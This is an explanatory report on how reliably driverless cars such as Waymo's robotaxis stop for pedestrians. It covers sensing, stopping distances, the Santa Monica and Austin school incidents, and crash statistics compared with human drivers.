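# Will self-driving cars reliably stop for pedestrians, and for how long?

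## What does it mean for a self-driving car to stop reliably?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car, using data from cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers call the hardware and software that do all the driving an automated driving system (ADS). Companies in the United States and China now run ADS-driven taxis with nobody at the wheel. Pedestrians encounter these cars daily, and they, along with planners and regulators, increasingly assume that such a car will stop for a person in its path. Whether they are right depends on which cars they mean and what counts as stopping.

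### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains the upper levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. General Motors and Ford sell these systems, usually called driver assistance, to the public. A Level 3 system lets the human stop watching under specified conditions, but they must stay in the driver's seat and respond when prompted. Very few cars have one. A Level 4 system does all the driving without supervision, within limits, and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself when something breaks. Level 5 would do the same under all conditions, but no such car exists. Here, "driverless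 car" means a Level 4 car with no human driver inside it or steering it remotely.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate feature found in many ordinary cars. It applies the brakes only when the sensors indicate that a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked. SAE classifies it as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and never takes over the driving.

The evidence on these systems is hard to pool, even though each involves a computer braking for a person. A test of emergency braking measures how well a car can correct a human's mistake at the last second. The human chose the speed, and on most trips does all the stopping. An ADS also chooses the speed, so it can slow down well before an emergency, but if its braking fails, no driver can brake instead. A family car's night-time score for emergency braking, good or poor, is therefore weak evidence about a driverless taxi with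 different sensors.

The crash record of a driver-assistance system reflects both the software and the person supervising it. IIHS points out that supervising is monotonous, that attention drifts, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Without a supervisor, those hazards disappear, but so does the chance that a person will brake when the software fails to. When a supervisor does brake in time, the software's failure doesn't appear in any crash record. Driver-assistance crashes can therefore show how a type of camera or program fails, but not how often driverless cars fail.

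Even one company's crash figures need to be separated by whether a human was supervising the automation. IIHS found 89 crashes of Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, and a human was supervising in 25 of them.

### The services now running

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. It operates in 15 US cities, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Earlier in 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

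For pedestrians, the number of miles self-driving cars drive matters more than the number of rides they give, which is the usual measure of growth. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to show that Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in California in the third quarter than in the quarter before, but drove 18% more miles, for a total of 33.3 million. Nearly half of those miles had no rider aboard, but the cars still had to stop for pedestrians.

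The other American services are much smaller. Zoox, an Amazon company, builds a car without a steering wheel. It serves the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas and has carried more than a million riders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). In July it won the first US exemption to charge for rides in such a car, capped at 2,500 cars a year (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026).

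Tesla's figures need more careful reading. In September the company announced one million miles without a human supervisor, and Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) adds that a safety monitor still rides in Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. Three months later Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether that total includes supervised driving. If it does, most of those miles may tell us little about driverless cars. On 11 November the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,302 Tesla cars and 1,297 Waymo cars, but Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) points out that a registered car is not necessarily in service.

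Robotaxi services in China operate at a scale comparable to Waymo's, but their public numbers are harder to interpret. Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go service operates in 30 cities worldwide and drove about 34 million "autonomous" kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, though "autonomous" does not necessarily mean driverless. Baidu's rival Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

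Waymo is the only company running driverless cars in the United States that publishes its driverless miles. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS concludes that nobody can know how common crashes are among the other companies' cars. Most of the numerical evidence on American driverless cars and pedestrians is therefore about Waymo's cars.

### Braking and yielding

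Stopping for a pedestrian can mean either braking or yielding. Braking is slowing or stopping to avoid a collision. Yielding is letting a pedestrian who has priority go first, whether or not a collision is near.

A car can be excellent at braking but bad at yielding. For example, a car that drives past everyone waiting at a crosswalk, because none of them has stepped into its path, could have a perfect crash record even though those people cannot cross.

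On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met an oncoming school bus that was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). It then sent a query to a human agent in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. There was no collision or injury, and the event appears in no crash statistics. The NTSB could reconstruct it because the bus had cameras that film passing traffic,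 and very few crosswalks have similar equipment.

Conversely, a car can obey the law and still hit a pedestrian. At a legal 25 mph, a car travels about 11 metres every second. If a child runs out from between parked cars five metres ahead, the car reaches the child in less than half a second. Ordinary tyres and brakes cannot stop the car in that distance, even if it brakes immediately.

School-bus laws exist largely because children getting on or off a bus may run into the road, and a driver who waits until one appears has often waited too long to stop. The laws therefore require drivers to stop beforehand. Yielding early leaves enough distance to brake, so a car that yields poorly has a smaller safety margin, even if it drives for a long time without hitting anyone.

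### A probability per encounter

In engineering, reliability is the probability that something does its job under stated conditions over a stated period. For a car and a pedestrian, the natural unit is the encounter, an occasion when a person is in the car's path or about to enter it, and the car will hit them unless it slows or somebody moves. The reliability of braking is the share of encounters in which the car slows or stops in time. Yielding needs a separate figure, calculated over the occasions when a person had priority.

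Both qualifications in the definition matter. "99.99% reliable" has no clear meaning without stated conditions, such as "for adults visible from 40 metres, on dry streets, at up to 30 mph". An average over all encounters could hide a much worse figure for children, or for rain at night. No car will stop in time in every case if the conditions include the child five metres ahead.

Published crash rates measure something else, namely collisions per mile. The link between the two is simple to write down. Let *e* be the number of encounters per mile, *r* the reliability of braking, and *a* the chance that the person gets clear when the car has failed to brake in time. Then

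collisions per mile = *e* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *a*)

Only part of the left-hand side is available. Companies do not have to report miles, and counts of encounters do not appear to be public. The value of *a* is also unknown, but it is surely not zero, because people look, hesitate and jump back.

Waymo lists seven crashes with an injured pedestrian, or about one for every 39 million driverless miles. The failure rate this implies depends heavily on how often encounters happen and how often people save themselves, as two invented examples show. If a car has an encounter every 10 miles, people save themselves in nine out of ten failures, and every remaining collision causes an injury, the car fails about once in 390,000 encounters. If encounters instead happen every 1,000 miles and people save themselves half the time, the same seven crashes imply a failure about once in 19,000 encounters, a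 rate twenty times worse. The crash rate is equally consistent with both. It could also stay flat while *r* got worse, if pedestrians became more careful around the cars, or rise with *r* unchanged if they became less careful.

When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, because police data on human drivers have the same limit. This makes the comparison fairer, but the count would omit a pedestrian who leaps out of the way, falls and breaks a wrist.

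The "stated conditions" for a driverless car begin with its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the ADS is meant to drive. A company or a regulator can change the domain at short notice. Waymo halted its freeway driving in the spring of 2026 and, as Hubbard recounts, resumed at the end of July. The Los Angeles Times reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

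The "stated period" is awkward because the driving software can change overnight. A release is one version of that software as installed across a fleet, and evidence about one release strictly applies only to that release. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, *n* encounters without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate worse than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. How much of that evidence still applies after an update depends on how much the update changed. In December 2025, after the first school-bus incidents in Austin, Waymo notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. The incident of 12 January came a month later.

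Whether a driverless car stops reliably also depends on the people who give it remote assistance, which is information or advice from a human elsewhere who doesn't steer or brake the car. In Austin, the software stopped correctly, but a person's wrong answer then set the car moving again. A test of the software alone would have scored that stop as a success. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, roughly one every 200 miles, though most of them presumably have nothing to do with pedestrians.

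### Who relies on the assumption

Someone stepping off a kerb needs the one approaching car to stop, so a fleet average is little help. The person cannot see which software release the car is running, and often cannot tell whether it is a robotaxi. Of the 1,302 Tesla robotaxis that Tesla Mag found in the Texas register, 729 were Model Ys, which look much like the Model Ys that private owners drive themselves or with driver assistance.

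Parents need self-driving cars to stop reliably for children, who are shorter than adults, harder to see behind a parked car and quicker to change direction. A good record of stopping for adults at marked crossings doesn't show that the cars will reliably stop for children. Some parents also trust the cars to carry their children. Waymo takes passengers aged 13 to 17 in eight cities, on accounts linked to a parent's.

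A street planner has to consider a longer period. A crossing may stay in place for decades, through many software releases and perhaps several companies, and human drivers will use the same street for much of that time. Anyone who leaves out a signal or a barrier because "the cars stop" is relying on every release from every company, and on the human drivers, to stop for pedestrians.

Regulators need to know that the assumption holds across a whole fleet, and to find out quickly when it no longer does. IIHS president David Harkey said in July that the current US data system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. In the meantime, regulators can act on incidents without waiting for an injury rate, as California did with its freeway ban. According to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, officials cited the cars'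 repeated entry into active construction zones where people were working, most recently on 5 November, when three cars drove into such a zone.

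## How does the car detect a person and stop in time?

To stop for a pedestrian, a driverless car's automated driving system (ADS) has to detect the person in the sensor data, predict where they are going, decide to slow down and apply the brakes. The car keeps moving while each step takes place. If a woman stepped off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph on a dry street, the car would reach her in about three and a half seconds if it didn't slow down.

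### From the sensors to the brakes

Cameras capture colour and fine detail, which help distinguish a person from a signpost. But they need light, and software has to infer distance from their images. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, but rain, fog and spray scatter its pulses. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching and works better in bad weather. Its image is coarse, however, and a person reflects far less of the signal than a car does. Waymo combines all three sensors, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras.

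In October 2026 Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. The company's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the main obstacle to running later was pets that are hard to see at night, such as a grey kitten on grey tarmac, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is also hard for a camera to see because of the low contrast, but a person is much larger than a kitten, so Musk's remark doesn't mean that the cars miss people at night.

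Next, a neural network trained on large numbers of labelled images or lidar scans marks the places that look like a pedestrian and gives each one a confidence score. The ADS acts only on scores above some threshold. A separate check can use lidar data to detect anything solid in the lane, and the car should then brake whether or not the network can identify it.

A single detection gives the woman's position. To get her speed and direction, the ADS has to match that detection with earlier and later ones, which is called tracking. If it does this ten times a second, the car moves 1.1 metres between detections. Tracking also keeps a record of people who pass behind a lamp post. But the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 lost her tracking history whenever its software reclassified her.

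The ADS then has to predict where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. People can stop or turn within a step, so the software usually tracks several possible paths, such as carrying on across, stopping in the lane or stepping back, and gives each a probability. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo uses a fast AI model and a slow one to predict what other road users will do. Prediction matters most before anyone is in the road. If a man is standing at the kerb looking at his phone, whether the car slows for him depends entirely on what the software predicts he will do.

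Planning software chooses a path and a speed, weighing the risk of a collision against traffic law, comfort and the cars behind. In the example, gentle braking at 2.5 metres per second squared (m/s²) would use 25 of the 40 metres. That leaves the ADS about 1.3 seconds to complete all the steps so far and still stop smoothly. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would leave about 2.8 seconds.

Finally, the computer requests a deceleration, and the brake controller builds up pressure until the pads grip. The tyres' grip on the road limits how quickly the car can slow down. In a family car, the driver can still brake with the pedal if the electronics fail. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so its makers need to duplicate the brake controller, its power supply and the computer that commands it. Tests of how well a car avoids collisions may not cover such failures. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the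 Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) exclude sensor failures and other faults from their scenarios, and say that Waymo checks those by other methods, such as hazard analysis.

American brake rules are still written for cars with a driver. The federal standard requires a foot control for the brakes, but Tesla's Cybercab normally has no pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has asked Tesla how it certified the car. Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole reply confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA has not said that the car breaks any standard.

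Engineers used to write detection, tracking, prediction and planning as separate programs. Newer designs merge some or all of them. In an end-to-end system, one neural network learns from recorded driving to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla describes its driving software this way. Such a network can respond to small cues, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, even if nobody wrote a detector for them. But after a failure, engineers may be unable to tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or expected her to wait. Some engineers therefore train the network to output its detections and predictions too, and add a separate program that can reject an unsafe path.

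### How long it takes

Companies running driverless cars don't appear to publish how long their cars take to reach full braking after a pedestrian comes into view. The closest measurements come from automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, tested ten models built between 2019 and 2022. An adult male dummy emerged from behind a fence at walking pace while the car approached at 20 or 30 mph, with the driver's foot off the brake. Taylor measured the time from when half the dummy was visible to when the car reached full braking.

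The median time was 1.17 seconds, and the middle 80% of times ranged from 0.88 to 1.50 seconds. The quickest car, a BMW iX, averaged just under 0.9 seconds, while a Volkswagen Golf took 1.97 seconds in one test. Cars with both radar and a camera were no quicker than cars with only a camera. In 12 of the 207 tests, all involving the Golf or a Land Rover, the car did not brake at all. Taylor suggests that something specific to those two cars, such as a badly calibrated camera, could be the cause.

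These times are probably pessimistic for a robotaxi, because an ADS doesn't have to wait for a driver before it brakes. But the tests were run in easy conditions, on dry tarmac in daylight with an adult-sized dummy. Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues, who tested emergency braking for Transport Canada, list the sensors, control unit, brake hardware, lighting and road surface among the things that reduce its performance in practice.

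### Stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the time before the brakes take hold and *a* the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before braking, and the second is the distance covered during it. The table assumes a level road and constant deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry surface or 4 m/s² on a wet one. The 0.5-second response is an assumption about a quick ADS. The 1.2-second response is close to Taylor's median, and slightly overstates the distance because his cars had already lost about 2 mph by the end of that time.

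| Speed | 0.5 s response, dry | 1.2 s response, dry | 0.5 s response, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 6.6 m | 11.3 m | 9.0 m |
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | 22.3 m | 21.2 m |
| 35 mph | 25.3 m | 36.3 m | 38.4 m |
| 45 mph | 39.0 m | 53.0 m | 60.6 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so going from 25 to 35 mph increases the distance in the first column by about 75%. Quick electronics shorten the stopping distance by the largest percentage at low speed. At 45 mph, a wet road adds more distance than the slower response does.

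### The person nobody can see

All this assumes that the sensors have a clear view. When someone runs out from behind a parked van, *d* is whatever distance remains at the moment they appear, and the formula gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

If a child appears five metres ahead on a dry road, a car that takes 0.5 seconds to respond can stop in time only if it is travelling at 12.5 mph or less. With perfect sensors and an infinitely fast computer, the response time would be zero and the limit would rise to 18.7 mph. Better detection could not raise it further, because the braking distance then depends on the tyres' grip on the road.

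Better sensors can sometimes make *d* longer. A lidar unit on the roof may pick up a head above a bonnet, and a low one may pick up feet under a chassis. A child standing behind a tall SUV is often invisible to both. The car can then protect the child only by driving more slowly or leaving more room beside the parked cars before the child appears. The car doesn't always have to stop completely, since a slower car also gives the child more time to get across.

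### Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the approach using footage from a school camera and the car. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but still hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

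According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the automated driving system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braking cut the car's speed to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include an impact speed.

Those two speeds allow a rough estimate of the speed from which the car could have stopped in time. Under constant deceleration, braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Here that amount is 17² − 6² = 253, whose square root is 15.9. If the car had begun braking at the same spot at 16 mph or less, it would have stopped at or just short of the girl. Since "about 17" could mean anything from 16.5 to 17.5, the threshold lies between roughly 15.4 and 16.4 mph. She had also crossed almost the full width of the car when it hit her, so a slightly slower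 car might have arrived after she was clear.

The speed limit at that point was 25 mph. But the crash happened only about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph school zone, and at 15 mph the car would have stopped with about a tenth of its braking distance to spare. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, inside that zone. This is an inference, which the car's speed log would confirm or rule out. The car had just turned at a stop sign, and even gentle acceleration could have taken it from under 15 mph at the boundary to 17 mph when it began to brake.

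### Waymo's model of an attentive human

Waymo also said that its peer-reviewed model predicts a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If that is right, the ADS made the impact much less severe, since a car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

The announcement doesn't give the response time behind the 14 mph figure, but the speeds allow an estimate. If the car and the modelled human both braked at 7 m/s², the car braked for about 3.6 metres before the impact and the human would have braked for about 1.3. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in about 0.3 seconds. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its car started braking that much sooner than an attentive person would have, which is easy to believe.

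The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) says nobody drives like this all the time. NIEON has no fixed reaction time, because real drivers don't have one. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) found that drivers in rear-end conflicts react sooner, and then increase their braking faster, when the situation is more urgent.

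It is often unclear when a driver should have started to react, so Waymo's researchers start the clock when the driver first has surprising evidence of a conflict, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains. The time from the start of the surprising event to the point where the evidence is complete is the ramp-up time. The model's response time is a straight-line function of it:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

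When a child suddenly comes into view, the ramp-up is short, so the modelled driver responds quickly. According to Kusano and colleagues, Waymo fitted the line relating ramp-up to response time to drivers who had their eyes on the road, and uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. This makes the modelled driver faster and therefore harder for the ADS to outperform. Once the modelled driver responds, its deceleration increases at a steady rate up to a maximum, as *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes. Waymo also simulates a swerve to each side and keeps the best of the three outcomes, whereas a real driver has to choose before knowing how each would turn out.

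The ADS beat this standard in a small simulation study by Waymo researchers. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, to simulate 16 conflicts that other road users had started. The simulated Waymo avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. That difference could easily be chance, although the Waymo also had a lower risk of serious injury in all 16 conflicts.

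The model's main limitation is that it doesn't assess how the car was driving before the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues state that NIEON starts with whatever the ADS was doing at that point. In Santa Monica, the modelled human starts at 17 mph because the Waymo was doing 17 mph. The comparison measures which reacts better from that speed, not whether 17 mph was too fast. In principle, a car that enters a street much too fast could still match NIEON, because NIEON would enter just as fast and hit the child too.

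Waymo reported in 2022 that in its earlier simulations of the Chandler crashes, its car prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another driver turn.

### Would a careful driver have been slower?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off, or taken another route, and would never have needed a panic stop. He notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues more broadly that a company can call a crash physically unavoidable only by ignoring how such a driver would have responded to the setting.

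NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during drop-off hours. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* argues, as Koopman does, that a careful driver who sees a street like this slows down before any child runs out, because one might.

In Waymo's defence, 17 mph was well below the limit, and many parents on the school run probably drive faster. A human with NIEON's reactions would have had to drive more slowly than the software, at about 13 mph, to stop in time. This estimate assumes that the ADS took between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds to start braking, and it uses the 0.3-second gap and the 7 m/s² above.

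Even so, Koopman's argument is stronger. The 14 mph figure is a credible answer to a question about reflexes, but by Waymo's own numbers, a car going one or two miles an hour slower would probably not have hit the girl. An ADS that reacts 0.3 seconds faster than a person can also drive slightly slower than a person would, delaying the passenger very little. It is harder to say whether a careful human would have been driving at 15 mph or 13 without seeing what was visible from the driver's position. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo through Axios to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

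In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model developed with Delft University of Technology that could address the question. ReD simulates a driver who keeps updating beliefs about what others may do and acts on them, which can mean slowing down before any conflict exists. In the preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the model's collision rates and reaction times were close to those of people in the same scenarios, although its reaction times varied less. Waymo's announcement doesn't apply ReD to Santa Monica.

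Neither federal investigation appears to have concluded. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary report on 3 March, and it appears not to have published a final one. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 January into whether the car showed appropriate caution, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times on 9 November, mentions that inquiry but gives no outcome. *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from the Albanian outlet Albeu, describes it as still under way.

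### Braking for nothing

One way to detect more people is to lower the detection threshold, so that the car brakes on weaker evidence. But it will also brake more often for shadows, plastic bags and pictures of people on the sides of buses. This false braking annoys passengers, and a sudden stop may cause the vehicle behind to hit the car.

Even a very low error rate can cause many unnecessary stops. If an ADS makes ten decisions a second and raises one false alarm per million decisions, it brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. In January, NHTSA estimated that 3,067 cars had Waymo's fifth-generation system. If each car in a fleet that size drove ten hours a day, the fleet would make about 1,100 unnecessary stops a day. A car that averages 20 mph and meets a pedestrian in its path every 1,000 miles would have one real encounter every 50 hours and nearly two false alarms in the same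 time, so most of its emergency stops would be mistakes.

Engineers can program the car to brake only after it detects a pedestrian in three frames in a row. If one frame in a hundred produces a false pedestrian, and the errors are independent, three in a row will happen once in a million. The two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels 2.2 metres. That is more than the extra distance the Waymo in Santa Monica needed to stop in time. The errors are also not really independent, since a life-size photograph on a bus shelter looks like a person in every frame. Combining different sensors helps more in this case, because the lidar data will show a flat panel.

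A gentler remedy is to match the car's response to the strength of the evidence. If an ADS estimates a 20% chance that a person is at the kerb, it can ease off the accelerator, which delays the trip by a second or two if nobody is there. It can brake hard only when a person is almost certain to be there. Koopman's careful driver does roughly the same.

There is little current evidence on how often driverless cars brake unnecessarily. An older study for NHTSA shows the trade-off between limiting alerts and preventing crashes in systems that only warn the driver. All the algorithms it tested gave more alerts than drivers would accept, and the one with the fewest alerts would have helped only about 20 to 25% of drivers avoid crashes like those in the study. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox after two of its test cars braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into the back of them.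 Zoox recalled the software the following year. These crashes show that unnecessary braking has hurt people, but not how often it happens.

Waymo's published collision tests don't measure how often the car brakes unnecessarily, because every scenario that Kusano and colleagues describe contains a real conflict. Their collision count also leaves out impacts to the rear of the car, and they don't estimate the risk that a hard stop creates for other traffic. Waymo also replays recordings of everyday driving through its software, which should reveal false braking, but it doesn't appear to publish the results.

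Crash reports are little help in judging how often the cars brake needlessly. Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, and its car was stopped in 82 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times. The count of 82 does not separate cars waiting at red lights from cars that had just braked for a shadow.

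## How often do driverless cars injure pedestrians?

Waymo counted seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million driverless miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance, or one every 2.9 million miles, so its cars had 93% fewer.

Compared with the benchmark, Waymo's cars did better with pedestrians than with road users in general. They had about 183 crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the car, 82% fewer than the about 1,024 expected from the benchmark. Pedestrian crashes make up 4% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 9% of the benchmark's.

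### Where the 93 comes from

Waymo estimates how many injury crashes human drivers would have over the distance its own cars have driven. It starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It divides the number of vehicles in injury crashes by the miles driven and multiplies that rate by its own mileage. It then makes two corrections.

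One adjustment to the human crash rate is for location. Suppose a city has 0.6 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles downtown and 0.1 in the suburbs. If people do a fifth of their driving downtown, the city's average is 0.2. A robotaxi company that does three-fifths of its driving downtown would have a rate of 0.4 even if its cars were as safe as human drivers in both places, so comparing it with the city's average would be unfair. Waymo divides each area into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there.

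The other correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the benchmark by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. It doesn't adjust its own count, because companies have to report to NHTSA every crash in which anyone alleges an injury.

The 32% is a national estimate for injury crashes of every kind. It may be too high for pedestrians, since drivers are probably more likely to call the police after hitting a pedestrian than after a crash that gives a passenger a stiff neck. Even if the police heard about every injured pedestrian, the expected number would fall from 93 to 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer than expected.

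### What seven crashes can show

Seven is a small enough count for luck to matter. Rare events that happen independently follow a Poisson distribution: if a fleet averages λ crashes over some distance in the long run, the chance that it has exactly *k* of them is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

A fleet with a true average of seven crashes would have exactly seven only about 15% of the time, and a fleet with a higher or lower average could also have seven. The usual 95% interval for the true average runs from 2.8 to 14.4. With an average of 2.8, a fleet would have seven or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and with an average of 14.4, it would have seven or fewer equally rarely.

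Compared with the expected 93, this is a reduction of between 84% and 97%, which is too large for luck alone to explain. However, the range does not account for errors in the expected figure, which are the larger concern.

### Has the record held?

Waymo updates its figures every quarter, and the count has grown over the three latest editions, for December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026.

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Crashes that injured a pedestrian | Expected from human drivers |
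|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 5 | 66 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 6 | 81 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 7 | 93 |

Subtracting the earlier totals from the latest ones gives two crashes over the most recent 100.6 million miles, a distance in which human drivers would have had 27. The crash added in the first quarter is presumably the one in Santa Monica.

The subtraction is approximate because Waymo revises the benchmark as well as extending it. In the Bay Area, the benchmark for all injury crashes fell from 7.47 per million miles in the December edition to 6.71 in the June edition. Waymo had merged its service areas there in the meantime, according to a company statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and more driving in quieter places would lower the average. Applying June's overall pedestrian rate to the new miles gives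 34 expected crashes instead of 27. Waymo also didn't add Atlanta's miles to the total until March, though its cars may have driven some of them in 2025.

Waymo's own count rises by one in each edition and shows no sign of revision, though a deletion and an addition could cancel out. Corrections do happen, and in its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) mentions a problem with two cases it had reported earlier. It also describes how it adapted to a change in the federal reporting rules that June. The new rules raised the threshold for minor property damage, but crashes with an alleged injury remained reportable, so the change should not have removed pedestrian injuries from the record.

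The cars had two crashes in 100.6 million miles, slightly fewer than the three or so expected at their earlier rate. But the 95% interval around two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so the true rate could have fallen by nine-tenths or more than doubled. If it had exactly doubled, there would still have been about a 1 in 15 chance of two crashes or fewer. The recent record is therefore good evidence that the cars still injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would, but much weaker evidence that they are as safe for pedestrians as they were a year ago. It also averages over many software releases.

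*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Pedestrian injury crashes were already significantly below the benchmark, and none of the 11 crash types the researchers examined was significantly above it. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's researchers had earlier found 80% fewer injury crashes of all kinds than the benchmark at 7.1 million miles, which is close to the 82% of June 2026.

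### An independent count

All of those figures come from Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, gives the full details of a separate estimate by IIHS. The researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024 and tried to keep only the crashes that would have appeared in police records if a person had been driving.

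The 1,692 reports described only 977 incidents, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each filed a report on every Cruise crash. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the incidents because they happened off public roads, because the automation was not driving, or because they were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. Three researchers then read the narrative for each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, with at least two having to agree. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and to be cautious they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

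Of those crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver, in about 50 million miles.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
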